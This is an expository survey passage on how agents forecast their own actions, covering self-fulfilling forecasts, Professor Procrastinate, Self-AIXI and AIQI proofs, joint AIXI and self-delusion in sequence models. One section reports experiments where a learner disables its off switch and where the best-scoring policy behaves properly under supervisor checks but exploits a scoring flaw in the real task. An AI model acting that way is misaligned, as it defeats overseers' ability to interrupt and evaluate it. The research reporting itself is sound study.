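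The figure of 120 was correct for a rare theft by an otherwise honest agent, but it is wrong for a policy of stealing. Similarly, only an agent that usually one-boxed could get 14 by two-boxing. Random actions can therefore solve the five-and-ten problem, where the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, but they can mislead an agent when its payoff also depends on its policy.

### Forecasts that change the choice

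An agent that forecasts its own action may also respond to the forecast. Let p be its forecast of the probability that it will take some action, and let f(p) be the probability that it takes the action once it has made that forecast. The forecast is consistent if

p = f(p).

The five-and-ten problem can have two consistent forecasts. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to taking the $10, and let f(p) be the probability that it takes the $10 after making that forecast. If p = 0, the agent can believe that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5 and f(0) = 0. If p is above 0 and the agent's conditional forecasts are well defined and correct, it takes the $10, so f(p) = 1. The consistent forecasts are therefore p = 0 and p = 1. Either will come true if the agent makes it, but p = 0 costs the agent $5, so an accurate self-forecast can still lead to a bad choice.

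Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent does whatever a predictor says it will do, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to announce. The agent can protect itself by choosing its responses well. For example, if it takes the $10 whatever the predictor says, the only accurate forecast is that it will take the $10.

Other forecasts are self-defeating, such as those of the lifeguard who confuses her two kinds of forecast. She stays in her chair if she is certain that she will swim out to rescue the swimmer, and swims out if she is certain that she won't. If f(p) is the probability that she swims out when her forecast of doing so is p, then f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so neither certain forecast is consistent. Demski and Garrabrant compare such cases to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere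 else.

An uncertain forecast may be consistent. If the lifeguard becomes steadily less likely to swim out as her forecast p rises, so that her probability of swimming out is f(p) = 1 − p, then p = 0.5 is consistent. If f is continuous, at least one consistent forecast exists, because f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. But if she swims out whenever p is below 0.9 and stays in her chair otherwise, no forecast is consistent, because f(p) is always 0 or 1, while f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.

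*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. In the lifeguard's case, the limit applies only to forecasts she knows about, which necessarily include her own. A colleague who knew her rule and her forecast could predict her perfectly, as long as he didn't tell her the prediction.

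The lifeguard can avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each action. The swimmer will probably drown if the lifeguard stays in her chair and survive if she swims out. Neither forecast depends on how likely she is to swim out, so she doesn't have to predict her choice before she makes it. The man in Death in Damascus can't avoid predicting his choice if he reasons causally, because where he expects Death to be depends on where he expects to go.

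## Forecasting one's own later choices

When the lifeguard forecasts what will happen if she swims out, she assumes that she will keep going once she is cold and tired, though she doesn't have to predict whether she will enter the water. The results of many actions depend on what the agent does next. A planner can assume that it will make the best choices later, or it can predict the choices it will actually make by supposing that it takes one action now and follows its existing policy afterwards.

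### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about these two assumptions since the 1970s. Their standard example comes from Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it this way. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't.

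Say agreeing and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing but not writing is worth 0. Actualists judge an option by what the agent would do after taking it, so they think the professor ought to decline, since she wouldn't write if she agreed. Possibilists judge an option by the best course of action it is part of, so they think she ought to agree.

The usual objection to possibilism is that if the professor follows it and agrees, she will bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knows her habits should surely tell her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, his parents should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Possibilists can add that the professor has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't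 write.

Actualism seems to excuse people from duties because of their own vices. It can also give the professor two duties that she can't both fulfil. She ought to decline, because declining has a value of 5 and agreeing has a value of 0, and she ought to agree and write, because doing both has a value of 10. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes a reply from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986. They argue that the professor ought to decline only because she wouldn't write. If she did agree and write, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

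Jackson and Pargetter also separated the question of how to evaluate options from that of which options to compare. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), the right set of options depends on what one wants to know. Smith's version of actualism counts a later act as an option only if wanting now to do it would lead the agent to do it. So if no resolution the professor makes today would lead her to write the comments, "agree and write" is not an option for her today.

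The dispute also arises when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In Christopher Woodard's example, a woman would enjoy a trip but is afraid of flying, and she won't board the plane if she buys a ticket. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her failure to board is irrelevant to whether she should buy one. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is within her control, so she should buy the ticket and board.

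Actualists and possibilists both accept that the student will get no offer if the professor agrees. An agent that wants to know what will happen if it takes an action therefore needs the actualist's forecast, even if possibilists are right about its duties.

The original case assumes there is a fact about what the professor would do. If there is only a probability p that she would write, agreeing is worth 10p on average, which is better than declining if p is above 0.5. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to actualism and possibilism for free agents whose future is open in this way.

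### An action that disables the agent

An agent may also fail to carry out a plan because it can no longer act. For example, an action might give a reward of 5 but disable the agent for the next four steps, while ordinary work gives a reward of 2 per step.

| Choice now | Forecast assuming free choice later | Forecast using a self-model | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling action | 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 | 5 + 4 × 0 = 5 | 5 |
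| Ordinary work | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 |

The planner that assumes free choice makes a false forecast when it expects 13 from the disabling action, which yields 5. Possibilists would also advise it to keep working, because a disabled agent can't work even if it chooses to.

More experience may not correct the forecast. *World-models containing self-models* describes a planner whose model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. After taking an action that disables it, the planner does nothing for four steps and correctly learns that doing nothing earns no reward. But its model cannot represent that the disabling action forces it to do nothing, so the next time it plans, it again assumes that it can disable itself and keep working.

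The proposed remedy is a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so learns that a disabled agent stays idle. The agent uses its action-conditional model for the action it is choosing and the second model for later steps.

A critic replied in the comments that a model of this kind ignores how the agent works, so it couldn't, for example, use the agent's source code to predict a choice the agent has never faced. Modelling the agent in full is difficult because the agent is much larger than any one of its hypotheses. An agent that runs every hypothesis up to l bits long for t steps needs about 2ˡ × t steps. With l = 20, a hypothesis would have to predict a computation about a million times longer than its own, so a practical self-model has to be approximate.

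### The policy improvement theorem

An agent that assumes its existing policy for later steps might seem stuck with that policy's faults. Reinforcement learning has a theorem that says otherwise. Let V_π(s) be the value of following policy π from state s, and let Q_π(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and then following π. Suppose that a new policy π′ chooses, in every state, an action for which

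Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s).

The policy improvement theorem says that π′ is then at least as good as π from every state. The proof replaces the old choices one at a time:

1. Making one new choice and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. This is the assumption.
2. After that new choice, the agent is in some other state, where the assumption applies again. Two new choices followed by π are therefore at least as good as one.
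3. The same reasoning covers three new choices, four, and so on. In the limit, the agent always follows π′.

If no single change of action would improve on π in any state, π satisfies the Bellman equation and is already the best policy.

The soda-can robot's existing policy is to search when its battery is high and wait when it is low, which makes a high battery worth about 7.33 and a low one worth 2. If the robot recharges once and then returns to this policy, a low battery is worth 0 + 0.5 × 7.33, or about 3.67, so it should switch to recharging. This forecast leads to a better policy, but it is too low because it is calculated as if the robot will wait the next time its battery is low. Once the robot always recharges a low battery, a low battery is worth 4.

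The proof holds only if the probabilities of what follows an action don't depend on the agent's policy, because each step uses the same probabilities even though the policy has changed. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that usually takes one box seems to gain by switching to always taking both, but it earns less once it switches.

### Self-AIXI and planning several steps ahead

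AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, plans by working out the best choice in every situation that could follow. Self-AIXI, from Catt and colleagues, predicts its later choices instead, with a self-model ζ that averages over the policies it might have. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [r(e) + γ V(h, a, e)],

where r(e) is the reward in percept e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing as ζ predicts.

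This leaves open whether the agent should update its self-model on the action it is considering. Suppose the professor thinks it 40% likely that she is diligent and would write the comments. Diligent people agree to 90% of such requests and dilatory people to 30%. If she counts agreeing as evidence of diligence, the probability that she is diligent rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 2/3, so agreeing is worth about 6.7 and she should agree. If she doesn't, agreeing is worth 4 and she should decline. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one of Catt and colleagues' formulas leaves out this update, which would make Self-AIXI use a kind of causal decision theory. They think this was probably unintended.

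An agent can also choose freely for a few steps and rely on its self-model after that. Meulemans and colleagues define the k-step version, apart from a scaling constant, by

Q₁(h, a) = Q(h, a),

Qₖ(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [r(e) + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(h, a, e, a′)].

With k = 1, the agent chooses only its current action. With k = 3, it works out the best choices for this step and the next two and uses ζ for everything later.

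An agent with a short planning horizon can come to act as if it had a longer one, as its self-model learns from its choices. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a reward at the end, and its self-model predicts that it will always turn back. If it plans one step ahead (k = 1) and relies on the self-model to predict later steps, it at first goes forward only when it is one step from the reward. Once the self-model has learned to predict this, going forward also looks good from two steps away, then from three. With k = 2, each round of learning adds two steps, so the agent would master an eight-step corridor in four rounds instead of eight. In the limit, it would behave like an agent that plans the whole route.

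The self-model can learn to predict that the agent will keep improving, instead of treating its existing policy as fixed. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent "self-learning aware".

Values that assume the agent's own behaviour are also usually easier to estimate than values that assume perfect behaviour. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

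### The gap in the convergence proof

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They assumed that the agent gives nonzero probability to its true environment and its own policy. Under these assumptions, its self-model becomes accurate, and the gain from changing only the current action shrinks towards zero. Let β be an upper limit on that gain.

A small β doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the best one, because the agent might need to change several actions together. To rule this out, they added an assumption that they called "sensible off-policy". Let the gap be the difference between the best possible value and the value the agent expects if it behaves as its self-model predicts. The average gap after the worst possible next action must be at most 1 + α times the average gap after the agent's usual action, where 1 + α is less than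 1/γ. It follows that

gap ≤ β + γ(1 + α) × gap, and so gap ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the gap is at most about 18 times β, so it goes to zero as β does. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in some exotic counterexamples.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) identifies two problems with the proof. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and the off-policy assumption nearly assumes the conclusion.

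### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the second problem with an agent on an island that would like to reach another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say that arriving is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying 0. If the agent trusts itself to swim with probability p, jumping is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

The agent jumps only if p is above 100/110, or about 0.909. An agent with p = 0.9 values jumping at −1 and stays where it is. It would have swum if it had jumped, since swimming is obviously better once it is in the water, but it never finds this out, like the agent that always takes the $5 bill.

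Catt and colleagues' assumption fails here whenever the agent distrusts itself too much to jump. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the swim takes one step after the jump. On the island, the best plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the agent expects 0, so the gap is 9. The assumption therefore requires the gap after jumping to be below 9 / 0.9 = 10. In the water, the best choice is worth 10 and the agent expects 110p − 100, so the gap is 110(1 − p). This is below 10 only if p is above 0.909, which is exactly when the agent would jump anyway.

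A two-step planner handles this version correctly. It chooses both the jump and the stroke that follows, so it values jumping by the better of swimming and sinking. Now suppose the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent could sink at any of them. The planner chooses only the jump and the first stroke, and relies on its self-model to predict the other nine. If it gives itself a 98% chance of swimming at each of those nine, it estimates its chance of arriving at 0.98⁹, or about 0.83, and stays on the island.

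Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents have this weakness for every fixed number of steps. Their agents start with a Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to worlds that a shorter program can generate. For each k, there is a computable environment and a choice of programming language for which the k-step agent never approaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though its prior gives some probability to the true environment. The result covers Self-AIXI, so it disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture.

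### Repairing the proof

The missing set of policies was the easier problem. An agent that predicts itself risks contradiction, like the lifeguard who does the opposite of what she forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random. They prove that the policies computable with such an oracle include a version of Self-AIXI. No ordinary program could answer all these questions exactly, but one can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely. The proof doesn't address the off-policy assumption.

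Meulemans and colleagues remove that assumption by letting the planning horizon grow without limit. In sink or swim, the agent jumps as soon as its plan covers the whole crossing. They still assume that the agent gives some probability to the true universe and to every possible history. The agent then approaches the best policy according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions it never tries. A longer horizon also takes more computation. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, a ten-step plan covers 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences.

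Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep one-step planning and make the agent explore. With probability τ, it picks at random from all available actions. They prove that Self-AIXI then comes within a small margin of the best possible value if it gives some probability to its true environment and to its own policy. The proof does not need the off-policy assumption.

The right exploration rate depends on the stakes. With two actions in the water and τ = 0.1, the agent swims with probability 0.95. After some random jumps, it learns this and values jumping at 4.5, so it starts crossing deliberately. With τ = 0.2, it swims with probability only 0.9, and it is right to stay on the island because its own random actions make the water too dangerous.

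Random exploration can also be fatal. Even with τ = 0.1, an agent that kept crossing would probably drown within 14 trips. Kim and Lee's guarantee compares the agent's performance with the best still possible given its history, so an agent that has drowned meets the standard trivially. Catt and colleagues had noted that agents meeting some especially strong standards of long-run optimality are certain to die.

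Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, doesn't predict its later actions one by one. It predicts z, its discounted total reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of a fixed set of values. If ψ(z | h, a) is its probability for z after action a, then it values the action by

Q(h, a) = Σ_z z × ψ(z | h, a).

AIQI takes the action with the highest value, except when it explores. Past rewards came from its own behaviour, so the forecast includes the effects of its later choices without a separate self-model. Each reward total becomes known only after H steps, so AIQI keeps several interleaved records, each of which stores a total at most once every H steps.

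AIQI's long-run shortfall from the best possible value is at most ε with probability 1. The theorem assumes that AIQI gives some probability to the true relationship between its actions and its later rewards, which depends partly on AIQI itself. Reflective oracles can again supply a suitable set of hypotheses. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exploration rate must be at most ε(1 − γ)/10. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this allows an average of one random action per thousand steps.

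The guarantee doesn't apply when AIQI learns from another agent's history. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then settle on a poor policy, even in a class of environments where some other agent could learn the best one. For example, if its records came from an agent that always jumped and sank, AIQI would predict drowning after every jump, even though AIQI itself would have swum.

### When the agent may lose control

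Planning every later step solves sink or swim, but it assumes the agent will carry out its plan. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose entering such a room is worth 10 if the robot works properly and −30 if it malfunctions, which happens half the time. AIXI would plan to work properly, expect 10 and keep going back. An agent that predicts its own actions would learn to expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 and stay out.

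For this reason, Wyeth prefers an agent that plans only one step ahead and has a joint probability distribution over its actions and percepts. He tried to show that this agent would be nearly optimal in a deterministic environment if it had enough self-trust, meaning that it gives probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, to the hypothesis that it is in its true environment and will keep choosing by its own rule.

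Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof requires the agent to assign roughly correct values to actions it doesn't take, but those values can be too low. In sink or swim, an agent might be 99.9% sure of the hypothesis that it follows its rule, under which it stays on the island. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so if the agent supposes that it jumps, it rules the hypothesis out, and only the remaining 0.1% determines what it expects to do in the water. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the result, but he doesn't believe it is true as stated.

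### Learners whose actions something else changes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learners that sometimes do something other than what their policy chose, because of damage or because a supervisor steps in. Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently because they make different assumptions about the next action. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, they move their estimates towards these targets:

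- **Q-learning:** r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that really comes next

Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning tries every action in every state infinitely often, it learns the same values it would learn if nothing ever changed its actions. Sarsa accounts for later changes but ignores any change to the action it is choosing now. The policy improvement theorem doesn't carry over to Sarsa in this setting, because a new policy can also change how the supervisor responds. Sarsa may have no policy it can settle on.

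One experiment used a small grid where the learner could drink whisky on the way to a goal. The whisky gave a small reward but made many later moves random. Suppose the whisky is worth 5, the goal is worth 50, and a drunk learner reaches the goal 60% of the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 50 = 55, while Sarsa values it at 5 + 0.6 × 50 = 35, which is less than the 50 it expects from staying sober. In the experiment, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky and the Sarsa agent avoided it.

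In another grid, a supervisor might stop the learner before it reached the goal, unless the learner first disabled its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone because its predictions didn't account for the interruptions. Sarsa disabled the switch because its predictions did account for them, and the same kind of prediction had kept it away from the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt designed a third test in which the supervisor responds to the whole policy. The learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and its choice is randomly reversed 10% of the time. In either task, the learner can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Before a real task, the supervisor checks what the policy would do in the simulation, and ends the episode with a reward of −3 if the policy would exploit the flaw there.

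| | Do the task properly | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated task | 0 | 1 |
| Real task | 2 | 3, unless the supervisor intervenes |

Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching it. Its policy earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 on average. Sarsa predicted that it would be caught in the real task and chose the simulation, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 on average. Both earned less than the 1.8 from choosing the real task and doing everything properly.

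An evolutionary method, which compares the total rewards of whole policies, found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, for an average reward of 2.7. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the scoring flaw obvious to the supervisor.

They also suggest a way to get the right behaviour with both the whisky and the off switch. If the designers record the move that a drunk learner chose, instead of the random move it made, the whisky's effect becomes part of how the world responds to the learner's choices, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. The learner would still leave the off switch alone if the designers keep treating the supervisor's interruptions as changes to its actions.

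## Models that predict actions and observations together

Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent from the last section, updates its beliefs about its own policy from its actions and, separately, its beliefs about its environment from its percepts. An agent can instead use one probability distribution that covers both policy and environment. Its past actions can then change its beliefs about the world, as when the driver infers from her bridge trip that she can probably use the extra lane. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should learn about the world this way.

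### Updating on actions as well as percepts

Meulemans and colleagues describe how such an agent learns. Let w(λ | h) be the probability of universe λ (a policy combined with an environment) after history h, and let ρ be the average forecast of all the universes, weighted by these probabilities. The agent updates twice in each time step, first when it acts and then when it receives a percept:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

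w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

The first update gives more weight to universes in which the agent was likely to take that action, and the second to universes in which the percept was likely to follow. A conventional Bayesian agent makes only the second update.

Suppose the driver considers two universes. In one, she has habit B and can use the extra lane. In the other, she has habit T and can't. She takes the bridge and arrives on time.

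| | Habit B, with lane | Habit T, no lane |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After she takes the bridge | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After she arrives on time | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| If she updates only on arriving on time | 0.583 | 0.417 |

She learns much more about which habit she has from her choice of route than from whether she arrives on time, because the habits differ more in how often she takes the bridge (90% versus 10%) than in how often a bridge trip is on time (70% versus 50%).

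Her route is evidence about the lane only because her prior links the lane to her habit. If she thought the two were independent, taking the bridge would still tell her about her habit, but the probability that she can use the lane would stay at 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with no such links in its prior behaves exactly like a conventional one. They measure the link in a given universe by

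log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where w(π) and w(ν) are the prior probabilities of its policy and its environment. For the driver this is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)], or 1 bit.

The link can improve an agent's predictions. The expected total prediction error in universe λ, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w(λ). The driver's true universe has probability 0.5 under the linked prior and 0.25 under independent beliefs, so the link lowers the limit from 2 bits to 1. These are only upper limits, and a linked prior can do worse in a universe where the link doesn't hold.

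Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are reasonable because simple universes should have a higher prior probability. Describing two copies of one program takes about half as much space as describing two different programs of similar complexity, so a universe that contains copies of the agent is comparatively simple. They prove that the Solomonoff prior, which gives simple universes a higher probability, always links the agent's policy to its environment.

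### Replacing the self-model

A model of this kind forecasts the agent's actions along with everything else. If the driver simply lets it run, it gives her the action-free forecast of 0.65, which doesn't rank her routes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore remove the self-model, ρ(a | h), and put a candidate policy π in its place:

ρ^π(a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, …) = π(a₁) × ρ(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, e₁) × ρ(e₂ | a₁, e₁, a₂) × …

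The agent's best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under ρ^π. The calculation must leave out the self-model because it predicts the choice the agent is now making. If the self-model were included, an action the agent had been unlikely to take would get little weight, however good its results.

The replacement is only partial because the forecasts of percepts, such as ρ(e₁ | a₁), still include the update on the action. That update depends on how probable the action was under each universe. The candidate policy sets how often the agent takes the bridge, but taking it still counts as evidence for habit B. The best response therefore uses the evidential reading, and it also needs a model that gives every action nonzero probability.

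Meulemans and colleagues chose this reading because it lets similar agents cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of interventions. They left out functional and policy-evidential decision theory, partly because these are hard to formalise for a long sequence of decisions.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard test of evidential reasoning about similar agents is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the other player acts alike with probability q, whichever action the agent takes. On the evidential reading, the expected payoffs are

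- **Cooperate:** 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q
- **Defect:** 1 × q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better if 7q > 5, so q must be above 5/7, or about 0.714. Against an exact copy, q is 1, and the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Against a player whose choice is unrelated to its own, q is 0.5, and it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. On the causal reading, defecting is always better, because the agent's choice doesn't change the probability that the other player cooperates.

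An agent may not know how similar the other player is to itself. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from a pool of possible policies.

Suppose α is 0.1 and half the pool would cooperate in the first round. Then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so both agents defect. Because a copy was certain to match and a stranger had only a 50% chance, each agent raises its probability that the other is a copy to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. If the pool stays evenly split, this probability reaches 0.31 after the second match and 0.47 after the third. By then q is about 0.74, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

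With a different pool, both agents would defect forever, even though they are identical and evidential. If half the policies in the pool always defect against a defector, a long run of mutual defection is not very surprising between agents that are not copies, so the probability of a copy can never rise above 0.18. Meulemans and colleagues also find that whether agents cooperate depends on their initial beliefs, in a version where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

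### Subjective embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues introduce the subjective embedded equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. It is a set of policies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, in the sense defined above.
2. Each agent's beliefs give every possible course of play its true probability, given the policies that the agents in fact have.

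Mutual cooperation between twins can meet both conditions. Each twin is certain that both will cooperate, and both do. But each gives its own defection a probability of zero, so the probability of what the other would do if it defected is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it with a limit. Suppose a twin gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. The probability that the other twin defects, given that this one does, is then ε/ε = 1 however small ε is, so they keep the value 1 when ε reaches zero. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3.

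Under a different limit, in which the twin assigns ε to defecting while the other cooperates, it would expect 5 from defecting, and mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium. Neither twin ever defects, so the twins cannot learn from observation which limit is right. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, an agent considering a change assumes that the others carry on as before, so it would also expect 5 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that if the agents believe the players' choices are independent, a subjective embedded equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

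Their convergence theorem covers agents that repeat a game forever, see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the game. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an exact best response to its beliefs, and the probability it assigns to any event is off by at most ε.

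The theorem requires each agent to give some probability to every possible history and to include the true universe, with the agent in it, among its hypotheses. (Strictly, the agent's model must give every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability.) The second requirement is hard to meet because an agent's policy depends on its prior. If a designer adds the agent's missing policy to the hypotheses, the prior changes, and the agent may adopt a new policy that is also missing.

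Meulemans and colleagues construct hypothesis classes that avoid this problem in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, as the proof about Self-AIXI does. The other uses a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself. Both are theoretical devices for idealised agents.

### Joint AIXI

An agent's own behaviour can fall outside its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The distribution averages over every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than these hypotheses, so the agent is not guaranteed to learn to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore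 ask how well it would predict its percepts if an adversary chose its actions.

They use the simplest environment they can, where each percept copies the action just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never settles on predicting that the next percept will match, although every earlier one did. The probability it gives the percepts so far, given the actions, shrinks towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs and has the copying environment among its hypotheses.

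Joint AIXI's model can fail because hypotheses also gain weight by predicting actions. Suppose one hypothesis gives each action a probability of 0.5 and gives probability 1 to the percept matching. Another predicts every action correctly but gives a match a probability of only 0.9. The second hypothesis's weight relative to the first grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 in every round, although it is worse at predicting percepts. A third hypothesis that combined the first's percept predictions with the second's action predictions would overtake both. But the universal distribution doesn't contain every such combination, and the adversary exploits this in constructing the sequence.

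The result is narrow, because no program could generate such a sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also found a partial fix. The universal distribution's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

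Reflective oracles remove the problem by making the agent's policy one of its hypotheses again. Wyeth adds that it then matters surprisingly little whether the agent has joint or separate beliefs, because the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment can learn to predict as if they were linked, and an agent that starts with joint beliefs can learn that the two are not linked.

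### Models that mistake their guesses for knowledge

Other researchers think an agent should never count its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) discusses sequence models, which learn to predict recorded behaviour and then act by doing what they predict. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert has been told which box holds the prize, so she always opens that one. The record shows which box she opened and what she found, but not what she had been told.

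In the record, every opened box contains the prize, so a model that learns from it will conclude that

P(prize | box 1) = P(prize | box 2) = 1.

This is correct for someone watching the expert. But when the model acts, it has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. It still assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and half the time it finds the frog instead. If the model treated its choice as an intervention, it would keep the two locations equally likely and assign probability 0.5 to finding the prize.

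Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. It can persist even when the model gets feedback, as in their second example, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of the expert lacks the expert's knowledge of which arm is best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no payout.

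| | Probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.2 |
| After the failure, if the pull counts as evidence | (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33 |
| After the failure, if the pull is an intervention | 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08 |

If the model counts its own pull of arm 3 as evidence, it becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best arm, even though the pull failed. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't. The odds on arm 3 against any other arm therefore double every time the model pulls it and fails.

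Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. When the pulls counted as evidence, the model settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five of its 20 pulls. When the pulls were interventions, the model tried more arms at first, but by the end of all three runs it was pulling the best arm almost every time.

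A language model can make the same mistake with its own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then writes as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the user's words as observations and the model's own words as interventions. The model then needs to learn both versions of every word, because either the user or the model could write it. With a vocabulary of two words, there are 2³ = 8 possible three-word texts without these labels and 4³ = 64 with them.

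### Remedies for self-delusion

The direct remedy is to leave the model's own actions out of its updates, but this requires a model of the hidden facts behind the expert's choices. A network trained only to predict the next item in a record doesn't provide one.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert will do, draws its own action from that prediction and observes the result. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done. Training penalises the model for giving her action a low probability, regardless of whether its own action was good. The model chose its past actions without access to the hidden fact, so they carry no information about it, and the model learns to disregard them.

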